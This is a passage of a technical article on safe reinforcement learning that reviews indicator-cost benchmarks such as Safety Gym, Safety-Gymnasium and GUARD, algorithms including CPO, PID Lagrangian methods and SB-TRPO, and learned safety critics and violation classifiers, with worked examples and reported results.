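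Hashimoto and colleagues estimate these probabilities from recorded transitions, because in practice the designer doesn't know how the system moves. They use cautious estimates and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance. When the designer also uses the same data to search for the set, they regard the method as a practical template that still needs separate certification.

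In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) call a policy ε-safe if the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. Their agent follows its learned policy only while a backup controller could still, with high probability, return the system to a region where the controller can keep it. Each step has its own error tolerance, and by the union bound the total risk is at most the sum of these tolerances. A tolerance of one in 100,000 per step, for example, limits the total risk over 1,000 steps to 1%. Tolerances that shrink fast enough extend the guarantee to an unlimited number of steps. The designer must supply both the backup controller and this region.

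With an indicator cost, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation if only the first violation counts and there is no discounting. Goodall and Belardinelli are therefore too broad in arguing that CMDP methods are unsuitable where safety is critical because they satisfy constraints only in expectation. However, a CMDP usually averages over starting states, while an ε-safe policy must meet its limit from each one. If a robot has a 10% chance of failing from one of ten equally likely starting positions and never fails from the others, its average risk is 1%, but its policy isn't ε-safe for ε = 0.01.

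## Benchmarks that score violations with indicator costs

To use an indicator cost, a designer only has to decide what counts as a violation. According to Northeastern University's *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, researchers typically choose indicators because it is hard to quantify how risky each decision is. Benchmarks then strengthened this habit. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, uses indicator costs in all its standard environments, and *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. However, *Cost Functions*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, describes binary (0 or 1) costs as "common but not required".

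### Robots, hazards and scores in Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing whichever button is highlighted, or pushing a box to a series of goals. The robot must avoid hazards (circles on the floor that it can move through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

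Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and tests whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 add unsafe elements, more densely in level 2. This makes 18 environments with constraints and nine without. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route.

The reward in these environments is dense, so a robot that moves 10 centimetres closer to its goal gets credit at once. The cost stays at 0 as the robot approaches a hazard, until it crosses the edge. The robot can sense how near each kind of object is with simulated lidar, but it has to learn which readings tend to come before a cost.

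The environment reports one cost for each kind of unsafe element, plus an overall cost that can be their sum or a single indicator. Ray and colleagues use the single indicator in their experiments, so a robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard gets a cost of 1, not 2. The first constrained level of the goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the same exemption applies in that benchmark's version of the level.

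Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's average return, its average total cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training. They include all costs in the cost rate, even those within the limit, because they consider equal totals to carry roughly equal risk. Safety Gym sets no cost limit. For their experiments they chose 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so the average training episode was within the limit if the cost rate was at most 0.025 per step. They rank any agent over the limit below every agent within it, whatever their rewards.

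Safety Gym's designers keep the cost separate from the reward because they object to fixed penalties. They also appeal to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the conditions that lead to harm. In reply to the objection that constraints only move the specification problem, they argue in part that splitting an agent's instructions into "do"s and "don't"s should make the "don't"s easier to learn and reuse. Safety Gym doesn't test this conjecture, since its designers wrote every cost by hand, but they recommend future research on learned costs.

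### How Constrained Policy Optimization updates a policy

Ray and colleagues used the benchmark to compare Lagrangian methods with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which had better theoretical support. CPO tries to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit. It extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a later benchmark, write the CPO update as

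$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

π_k is the current policy and π is the new one. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same for cost. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would take.

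One update goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the current policy and estimates its expected cost and both kinds of advantage.
2. CPO uses the advantages to predict the return and cost of nearby policies without running them.
3. It replaces both predictions with straight-line approximations, and picks the change that promises the most return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
4. If no permitted change would bring the cost within the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost most.
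5. It tests shorter and shorter versions of the step until one passes a check against the data.

For example, take a policy with two adjustable numbers. Raising the first by 1 makes the robot cut corners and adds 4 to its cost, and raising the second by 1 makes it steer better and adds 10 to its reward. Let the trust region be a circle of radius 1, so the squares of the two changes can add up to at most 1. If the cost is 27 and the limit is 25, CPO has to lower the first number by 0.5. That leaves √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87 for the second, and the predicted reward rises by 8.7. If the cost is 40, the largest allowed change lowers it only to 36. CPO then lowers the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, although raising the second would not add to the cost.

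CPO has a bound on how far each update can exceed the limit. The bound accounts for prediction errors in step 2, but not for the straight-line approximations in step 3. The Lagrangian methods have no such bound.

### CPO's defeat

Ray and colleagues expected CPO to do well, and it didn't. They averaged results over all 18 constrained environments, with three runs in each, and divided them by the results of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that ignores cost:

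| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

If PPO finished with a cost of 125 in an environment with a limit of 25, CPO's score of 0.593 would correspond to a cost of about 84, and the Lagrangian version of TRPO's score of 0.018 to a cost of about 27. CPO's higher return doesn't help its ranking under the rule above.

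This cut the Lagrangian methods' return to between a quarter and a third of PPO's. On the four-legged robot they kept almost none of it (0 and 0.054), so they met the limit largely by failing at the task. CPO's excess cost on that robot was 1.065, slightly higher than that of PPO, which has no constraint.

Ray and colleagues attribute their result, which contradicts the 2017 paper's, to CPO's approximation errors, and infer that their environments are harder than that paper's. But they also left out the learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments used to reshape the cost, so CPO had only the bare indicator to learn from. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this omission. They tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that each may be capable of better results.

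Later comparisons have been mixed. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, by Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, also uses a limit of 25. On a task where Point drives in a circle between two walls, CPO finished with a cost of 13 and a return of 36, while TRPO with a multiplier finished with a cost of 75 and a return of 20. On a goal task, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower cost than CPO, 27 against 43, but both exceeded the limit. These results are averages over three runs, each tested for ten episodes, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is better, but they suggest that the 2019 ranking depends on the task and the implementation.

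### A multiplier that reacts sooner

The classical Lagrange multiplier update makes cost oscillate around the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* shows this on a Safety Gym task where the Doggo robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier both oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

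PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a common type of industrial controller. If e_k is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit in round k, the new multiplier is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big)$$

The sum is the classical update. The other two terms respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing, and the designer chooses the three weights. With a limit of 25 and both K_I and K_P equal to 0.1, a falling cost gives these multipliers:

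| Round | Cost | Sum only | Sum and current excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

When the penalty depends only on the accumulated excess, it is weakest when cost is highest and keeps growing until cost is almost at the limit, so it pushes the agent well below the limit. Adding the current excess doubles the penalty in the first round and lets it fall by the third. Stooke and colleagues explain this by treating training as an oscillating system. In an idealised continuous-time version, the added term damps the oscillations as friction damps a pendulum's swing, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later.

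PID Lagrangian methods had the best reported results on Safety Gym at the time. In their own comparison, however, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian versions of TRPO, even after a lot of tuning. On a goal task with the Car robot, the PID version had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary version. The update uses only the average cost, so it can steady the average from round to round while some episodes still have very high costs.

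### What Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD changed

Safety Gym depended on a software interface whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym directly on the physics simulator. They added a racing car, a four-legged "ant" and a pair of robotic hands, as well as tasks in which several agents control parts of one body and tasks with only camera images as input. They also published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and tested them in 54 environments.

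The new velocity tasks reward a simulated robot for moving fast and attach a cost to speed. The environment must assign this cost only to speeds above some threshold, because Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that CPO trained a hopping robot to an average cost of exactly 0 in one of these tasks. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity, which would make it continuous, but under that rule alone any moving robot would have a positive cost. The older constraints still apply on entry or contact, and Ji and colleagues add walls that the robot must not cross in the circle task.

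GUARD, an extension of Safety Gym, has 11 robots, including a drone, a walking humanoid and two robot arms, and adds tasks such as chasing moving targets and keeping intruders out of a protected area. Some of its hazards float in three dimensions, and others, called ghosts, move slowly towards the robot. Ghosts follow the same cost rule as stationary hazards, so researchers can raise the difficulty without changing how cost is calculated. All eight of GUARD's algorithms are built on TRPO with identical networks, so differences in their results are more likely to come from how they handle safety.

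Unlike Safety Gym, GUARD sets the target cost to zero. CPO, a variant of it and the Lagrangian methods all had trouble reaching that target. Zhao and colleagues write that methods that correct each action with a separate layer can reduce cost further than the others, but they also rank these methods last on safety in a comparison across four test suites. They explain the poor results by saying that correcting actions works on simple robots but fails on complex ones, where it is hard to predict how an action affects cost.

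GUARD's claim that most of the algorithms behave more safely when ghosts replace stationary hazards may also be misleading, because it relies on cost relative to unconstrained TRPO, which rises when ghosts chase the robot. If TRPO's cost doubled from 10 to 20 while a safe algorithm's cost rose from 5 to 8, the relative cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 even though the safe algorithm had 60% more violations.

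### Limits that mean different things

The limit of 25 was chosen for one set of experiments, and many later papers kept it, though it doesn't always apply to the same quantity. Ray and colleagues apply it to the undiscounted total cost of an episode, which is also what papers usually report. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with discounted costs, as does the CPO update above.

In an episode of 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, 25 evenly spread violations have a discounted total of only 2.5. A limit of 25 on the discounted total would therefore allow about 250 evenly spread violations per episode. No fixed conversion solves this, because the discounted total depends on when the violations happen. For 25 violations, it is 22 if they fill the first 25 steps and almost 0 if they fill the last 25.

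Algorithms can avoid the worst of this problem by comparing the limit with the undiscounted total. But if they still use discounted advantages to decide which actions to discourage, they barely penalize an action for leading to a violation 500 steps later.

Even a correctly applied limit of 25 allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in violation. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a violation stands for, and the benchmark assigns the same cost of 1 to crossing a painted circle and hitting a moving object. The limit also applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. In the Car goal task above, Sootla and colleagues found average costs between 13 and 20 for CPO, both multiplier methods and unconstrained TRPO. All four would have met a limit of 25, but for each of them, one episode in ten had a cost of about 50 or more.

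Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit for existing algorithms from 0 to 15 to test how much reward a looser limit would add. On easier tasks, the policies used the extra allowance and became much less safe, but earned little more reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

### Counting consecutive violations

A total cost also doesn't distinguish a robot that clips the edge of a hazard several times from one that drives straight through it. Eckel and colleagues give an example of two paths with similar total costs, one with eight violating steps in a row and the other with never more than three in a row. They consider the second path safer. They also consider it more useful for learning, because it shows the agent where the boundary is.

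The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) measures how long violations last. Each episode's score is its longest unbroken run of violating steps divided by its length. EMCC is the highest score in each batch of training episodes, averaged over batches. The experiments split training into thirds and average only the worst 10% of batches in each third. An EMCC of 0.5 means the worst violations lasted half an episode.

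EMCC can differ sharply from the usual measures. In the hardest version of a small custom test task, CPO and an algorithm that limits conditional value at risk had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50, respectively. The second algorithm's final policy had almost no cost, so neither the cost rate nor the final score showed that some of its late training episodes were in violation for half their length.

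A low EMCC doesn't mean a policy is safe either. In three versions of the test task, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest or nearly the lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to cross the forbidden region by the shortest route. Each crossing took about 9 of an episode's 50 steps, which gave an EMCC of around 0.19, but the cost of 9 was well above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

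EMCC also depends on batch size, which they don't discuss, because it uses the worst episode in each batch. CPO and TRPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, and the other algorithms collected one. If one episode in a hundred spends half its length in violation and the rest have no violations, the worst 10% of batches average 0.05 with one episode per batch. With ten per batch, nearly 10% of batches contain a bad episode and the worst 10% average about 0.48, so the same behaviour scores almost ten times worse.

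This weakens one of the main examples. On the Point circle task, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower cost rate than a Lagrangian algorithm that learns from stored experience (0.17 against 0.33) but a much higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.58 against 0.21). TRPO's batches had 20 episodes each, which could account for some of the gap in EMCC. The previous comparison is more reliable because CPO had the lower EMCC despite its larger batches.

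EMCC can be computed from the indicator cost alone, so any benchmark that records violations at each step could report it. It measures how long a violation lasts. Duration may be a fair proxy for severity when the hazard is on the floor, but not for a collision, because even the most violent impact can be over in one step.

### Aiming for no violations

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit makes no sense when a violation is catastrophic, and they designed their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), to aim for zero cost. They assume training happens in simulation, so only the final policy has to be safe.

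Under a limit of zero, CPO spends much of its time in the mode where it ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can keep it from ever reaching the best policy. In a simplified version of their example, a robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another risks a collision. The best policy is to enter and always take the safe action. But CPO lowers the robot's probability of entering, because that reduces cost fastest, and never raises it again. If the robot initially enters half the time, it can never earn more than half the available reward.

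At each step, SB-TRPO computes the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, requires only a fraction β of it, and uses the rest of the step to increase reward. In the earlier example with two adjustable numbers, the largest possible reduction was 4, so β = 0.75 requires a reduction of 3. SB-TRPO achieves this by combining three quarters of the step that is best for cost with one quarter of the step that is best for reward. The predicted cost falls by 3 and the predicted reward rises by 2.5, whereas CPO would have gained no reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the exact version of this update converges to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward possible at that cost. The practical version mixes estimated steps and has no such guarantee.

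They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five runs each, β = 0.75 throughout and a limit of zero for all the rivals. They report the share of episodes with no violation at all, and a "safe reward" in which any episode with a violation counts as 0. The table shows safe reward followed by the share of clean episodes:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO with a multiplier |
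|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5; 99% | 0.96; 99% | 11; 81% |
| Point, push | 0.33; 79% | −1.2; 77% | −0.49; 78% |
| Car, push | 0.38; 71% | −1.3; 93% | −0.19; 89% |
| Point, goal | 1.6; 68% | −1.3; 86% | 0.09; 79% |
| Car, goal | 1.4; 66% | −0.73; 82% | 0.23; 75% |
| Hopper, velocity | 860; 100% | 880; 100% | 72; 60% |
| Swimmer, velocity | 48; 98% | −3.8; 99% | 1.3; 33% |

In 2019, CPO earned reward but broke the constraint with a limit of 25. With a limit of zero, it is among the safest methods but barely does the task. SB-TRPO balances reward and safety better, though it isn't the safest algorithm on the push and goal tasks with the Car, or on the goal task with Point. Its lead is partly a result of the setup, because most of the other methods were designed for positive limits. At a limit of zero, a classical Lagrange multiplier can only rise, so its starting value matters a great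 deal. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and treat it as a reason to design algorithms specifically for zero cost.

The goal tasks also show that whether an algorithm looks safe depends on the score. With Point, 32% of SB-TRPO's episodes had a violation, yet its average cost of 18 would count as safe by the usual standard of 25. The episodes with violations averaged about 56 violating steps each (18/0.32). None of the algorithms came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates from limited data, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding separate safeguards when a policy is deployed.

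## Experiments on learning from rare violation signals

Several research groups have kept the indicator cost unchanged and trained a model to predict it, so that the agent is warned before a violation. The practical questions are how many violations it takes to train a useful model, and how many violations the model then prevents.

### How a safety critic carries a violation backwards

A safety critic, Q(s,a), estimates the probability of a later violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It learns much as ordinary value functions do, by computing each estimate from its own estimate one step later. Let I(s) be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and let the episode end at the first violation. The update is then

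$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where s' is the next state and a' is the action the policy takes there. In practice Q is a neural network, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides over many recorded steps.

Suppose a robot walks forward through a corridor with three positions, only the last of which is unsafe, and γ = 0.9. All estimates start at 0, and each round updates the three positions together:

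| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one round | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three rounds | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The warning moves back one position per round.

The robot is certain to fail from position 1, so the estimate there is below 1 only because of discounting. Discounting also delays the warning. The speeding car in the earlier example was 22 steps from the wall when it could no longer stop. At γ = 0.9, a certain crash 22 steps away has a value of 0.9^22 ≈ 0.098, so an agent that rejects only actions rated above 0.1 would go ahead.

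The estimates also depend on what the robot does next. If position 2 has a side exit that the robot takes half the time, stepping forward from position 1 has a value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405. If the robot always takes the exit, the value is 0.

### Pre-training where failures are acceptable

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, a method that lets the agent fail in an easier task. These failures train a critic to rate the risk of each action, and the critic is then reused in the target task. The agent first trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions and so produces a wide range of failures. A critic trained on all of this data would be too pessimistic, because it would rate a cautious action as risky if the agent had once followed it with a reckless one. SQRL therefore trains the critic on new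 episodes in which the agent already avoids actions the critic rates as too risky.

At each step, the policy proposes several actions, and the critic estimates the risk of each. The agent discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold ε and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but earned little reward for the rest of the episode. During pre-training, the agent prefers actions just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from these about where the boundary is. In the second task, a Lagrange multiplier on the estimated risk also pushes the policy towards actions that would pass.

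The three tasks were simulated. In one, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. In another, a four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after pre-training at 0.3. In the last, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than in pre-training without dropping it. The comparison included SAC without a safety critic, CPO and three methods based on cautious or risk-adjusted estimates of return, all trained in the same two phases.

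With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava in about 1% of cases while learning the second task, and the legged robot fell about 5% of the time. With SAC, the legged robot fell about three times as often. SQRL had the fewest drops on the cube task, but SAC turned the cube better. These rates cover only the second task, so they exclude the failures used to train the critic.

The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. At ε = 0.05 the agent walked around the lava, and at ε = 0.2 it used the bridge.

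Srinivasan and colleagues prove that filtering keeps the discounted probability of failure within ε throughout the second task, but only under assumptions that they don't make in their experiments. The critic must be exact, pre-training must cover every state and action that comes up later, and every safe state must offer a safe action. The proof also assumes that any step that can lead into an unsafe state does so with a probability above ε, which excludes rare accidents. At ε = 0.05, the theorem doesn't apply to a robot with a one in 1,000 chance of slipping off a ledge at each step, although that robot would fall in 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

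### Overestimating risk on purpose

Filtering makes a critic's underestimates more harmful than its overestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 10%, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates then averages about 2%. An agent that takes the action with the lowest estimate would therefore usually choose one that appears to meet a 5% threshold but has a true risk of 10%.

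Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately push the estimates up. Their agent receives only a binary failure signal and needs no pre-training task. Its critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where D is the recorded data, π is the current policy and y is the target from the ordinary update. The bracket lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the policy would now choose, and α sets the strength of the effect.

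With finitely many actions, setting the derivative to zero gives the change for each one:

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

Here β(a|s) is the action's share of the records in that state. For example, two actions might both have an ordinary estimate of 0.2, with α = 0.1 and a policy that chooses each half the time. If one makes up 10% of the records and the other 90%, the first action's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's falls to about 0.16. The average over the policy's choices rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. The critic's risk estimates are therefore higher on average, especially for actions that are rare in the records, but it can still underestimate the risk of a common one.

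The agent uses this critic to filter its actions. According to the paper, it samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass the threshold, or the lowest overall if none passes. Both rules pick the action with the lowest estimated risk in the sample, so the threshold would have no effect on a filter built this way. The designer's limit on the failure probability would still affect the policy through a Lagrange multiplier.

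Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. Two involved steering a point or a car through a maze with traps. Two involved pushing a block with a robot arm, in one case without toppling it and in the other without leaving a marked area. The fifth was walking with a four-legged robot. They compared the method with CPO, an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, and a critic that uses an ensemble of networks to estimate uncertainty. The limit was a 3% chance of failure per episode.

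The paper reports up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe exploration methods, at similar or better reward. It plots the failure counts as curves averaged over four runs, so the exact gain on each task is hard to state. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures by the end, so much of the advantage was in reaching that level sooner. When the researchers set the limit to zero, there were still "quite a few failures", because a new critic is inaccurate until it has seen some failures.

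A theorem in the paper bounds the failure probability of every new policy, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a typical limit of 0.01 on how much an update can change the policy, one term of the bound is about 1,400 times the largest average change in expected future cost that the new policy causes in any state. The bound is therefore above 1, and so uninformative, unless that change is below about 0.0007 or the deliberate overestimate cancels the term.

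### Planning with a learned violation classifier

In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe their problem as learning from "sparse indicator signals for constraint violations". Their agent starts without knowing how its environment works or which states are unsafe, and it learns the two separately.

The agent trains four or five neural networks to predict the environment's next state, each on a different 80% of the data. The networks disagree where data are scarce, which shows that the prediction is unreliable there. The agent also trains a classifier made of decision trees to label states as safe or unsafe. If 1% of the recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is 99% accurate but detects no violations. The agent therefore stores safe and unsafe states separately and limits the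 ratio of safe to unsafe states in training.

The planner, called the robust cross-entropy method, then works as follows:

1. It draws 500 random sequences of eight actions.
2. It runs each sequence through every network. The predicted cost at a step is the worst that any network gives, so if three networks put the robot beside a hazard and one puts it inside, the step counts as a violation.
3. It discards the sequences with a predicted violation and keeps the 12 with the most reward. If every sequence is unsafe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest predicted cost.
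4. It draws new sequences close to the ones it kept, and repeats this up to eight times.
5. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

The researchers compared the robust cross-entropy method with two planners that use the same networks and classifier but subtract a large penalty for predicted violations. One of them, the ordinary cross-entropy method, always keeps 12 sequences. If only five are safe, the seven unsafe ones still shift the next round towards the hazard, whereas the robust method would continue from the five safe ones.

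The table gives the total violations in the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym's goal tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had 62% to 93% fewer violations than the better of the two alternatives but earned slightly less reward. On the harder Point task, it still averaged 23 violations per 1,000 steps, just under the usual benchmark limit of 25.

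The savings in data were larger. On the easier Point task, the planners converged after 10,000 steps, half of them random, while a model-free Lagrangian method took 4 million. That is a factor of 400, though Liu and colleagues report it as 40. They gave their agent the relative coordinates of nearby objects instead of Safety Gym's simulated lidar, because coordinates are easier to model. A robot with only raw sensor readings might not save as much data.

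### States from which failure is unavoidable

The robust planner looks eight steps ahead and its classifier evaluates one state at a time, so neither would stop a car from reaching a speed at which it hits a wall 22 steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) addresses this case. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022), Thomas, Luo and Ma's method trains an ensemble of models of the environment and treats every unsafe state as absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there and receives a penalised reward.

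The penalty must be large enough that no reward collected on the way makes the crash worthwhile. Let the reward per step lie between r_min and r_max, and let the agent receive −C at every step after a failure. Suppose that wherever failure is unavoidable, it happens within H steps. The best return available to a doomed agent must then be lower than the worst return available to a safe one:

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-\gamma^{H}C}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

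With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 22, the penalty per step must exceed 0.25 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, it must exceed about 9.2 because a crash 22 steps away is discounted much more heavily.

The agent also has to learn about the crash from its model. If it simulates only ten steps, a plan that ends in a collision at step 22 looks harmless, unless the agent's value estimate for the tenth state already accounts for the collision. Longer plans solve this but accumulate more prediction error. The condition on C also covers only crashes that are certain to happen. An action with a 1% chance of causing a crash adds only 1% of the penalty in expectation, which may not deter the agent if C is just above the minimum.

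Zhang and Guo tested the method on simulated ant, cheetah, hopper and humanoid robots. Each episode ended when the robot fell. The method achieved high returns with few violations, while two model-free penalty methods violated the constraint more often and had much lower returns.

### Comparing unsafe steps with ordinary ones

Zhang and Guo's own method needs no model of the environment. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state and action lead to an unsafe state. The difficulty is that an agent can observe that a step led to a violation, but can hardly confirm that a step never would. They therefore don't ask for safe examples. The classifier F compares steps from unsafe trajectories with steps drawn from all trajectories, and the risk follows from Bayes' theorem:

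$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid s,a)=\frac{F(s,a)}{1-F(s,a)}$$

Suppose 10% of trajectories are unsafe, and a certain manoeuvre makes up 12% of the steps in unsafe trajectories and 2% of steps overall. Then F = 0.012/(0.012 + 0.02) = 0.375, and the risk of the manoeuvre is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. The calculation needs the right share of unsafe trajectories. If training used equal numbers of steps from unsafe trajectories and from all trajectories, the ratio would be ten times too high.

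The paper's algorithm departs from this definition because it stores only the last step before each violation as an unsafe example. A classifier trained on those examples would learn to recognise the final mistake, and would rate earlier steps as high-risk only if they resembled it.

The agent subtracts λ times the estimated risk from its reward at every step, and it ends the episode early when the estimated risk of the next step exceeds 0.9. Zhang and Guo derive a minimum λ by assuming that risk rises linearly along an unsafe trajectory. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a trajectory that starts with no risk and fails after 100 steps, λ must exceed about 18. But this bound relies on penalties from the last ten steps, when risk is above 0.9, and the early stop normally prevents the agent from taking those steps.

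In their experiments, with three runs per task, the classifier did better than the method of Thomas and colleagues on the hopper and the humanoid, and slightly worse on the ant and the cheetah, where it needed more unsafe examples at first. So keeping violations low on these tasks didn't require a model of the environment, though three runs are too few to establish which method is better.

### What the predictors need, and where they fail

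| Method | Main requirement | Where the agent gets its unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained safety critic | An earlier task that covers the states of the later one | Failures in pre-training |
| Conservative safety critic | No extra task or model | Failures early in training |
| Robust cross-entropy planner | A model that is accurate for eight steps | Random driving at first, then its own violations |
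| Planning with absorbing failure states | An accurate model, and failure within a known number of steps | Violations during training |
| Contrastive classifier | A way to end an episode before the violation | Violations during training, or a list of unsafe states |

Ending an episode early is harmless in a simulator because the simulator resets. A car on a motorway can't reset, so it needs something like the emergency stop in Wachi and colleagues' MASE algorithm.

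All five methods depend on unsafe examples. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, a million recorded steps contain one failure. If a network trains on random batches of 256 steps, about one batch in 3,900 would include that failure. Sampling unsafe examples more often, as Liu and colleagues do, solves this problem but distorts the predicted probabilities. Raising the share of unsafe examples from 1% to 50% multiplies the predicted odds by 99, so a state with a true risk of 1% gets an estimate of 50%. A designer who wants to enforce a 5% limit would need to correct the estimate for this change, though a planner that only needs a cautious yes or no can use it uncorrected.

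Underestimated risk is harder to fix because it occurs where there are few data, and the agent gets no sign of it until it fails. A conservative critic raises risk estimates for actions that are rare in its data, and ensemble methods use disagreement between networks as a sign of danger. Neither helps if all the networks make the same mistake, for instance because no recorded episode included a wet floor.

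### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) examined how far pre-training can reduce failures in systems that have no emergency stop. The experiments used simulations of a cart balancing a pole and of a drone, both of which fail if the agent acts at random or does nothing. In pre-training, a safety policy learned to recover from a wide range of starting positions. A second policy then learned to reach different goals, and the agent switched to the safety policy whenever its critics estimated that recovery was becoming doubtful.

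The worst run on the cart had 27 failures in 500,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so at most 2.7% of episodes failed. The worst drone run had seven failures in a million steps, or at most 0.35% of episodes. Some runs had no failures. An ordinary goal-reaching algorithm failed far more often but reached about 98% of its goals on the cart. The safer agent reached 70%, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track.

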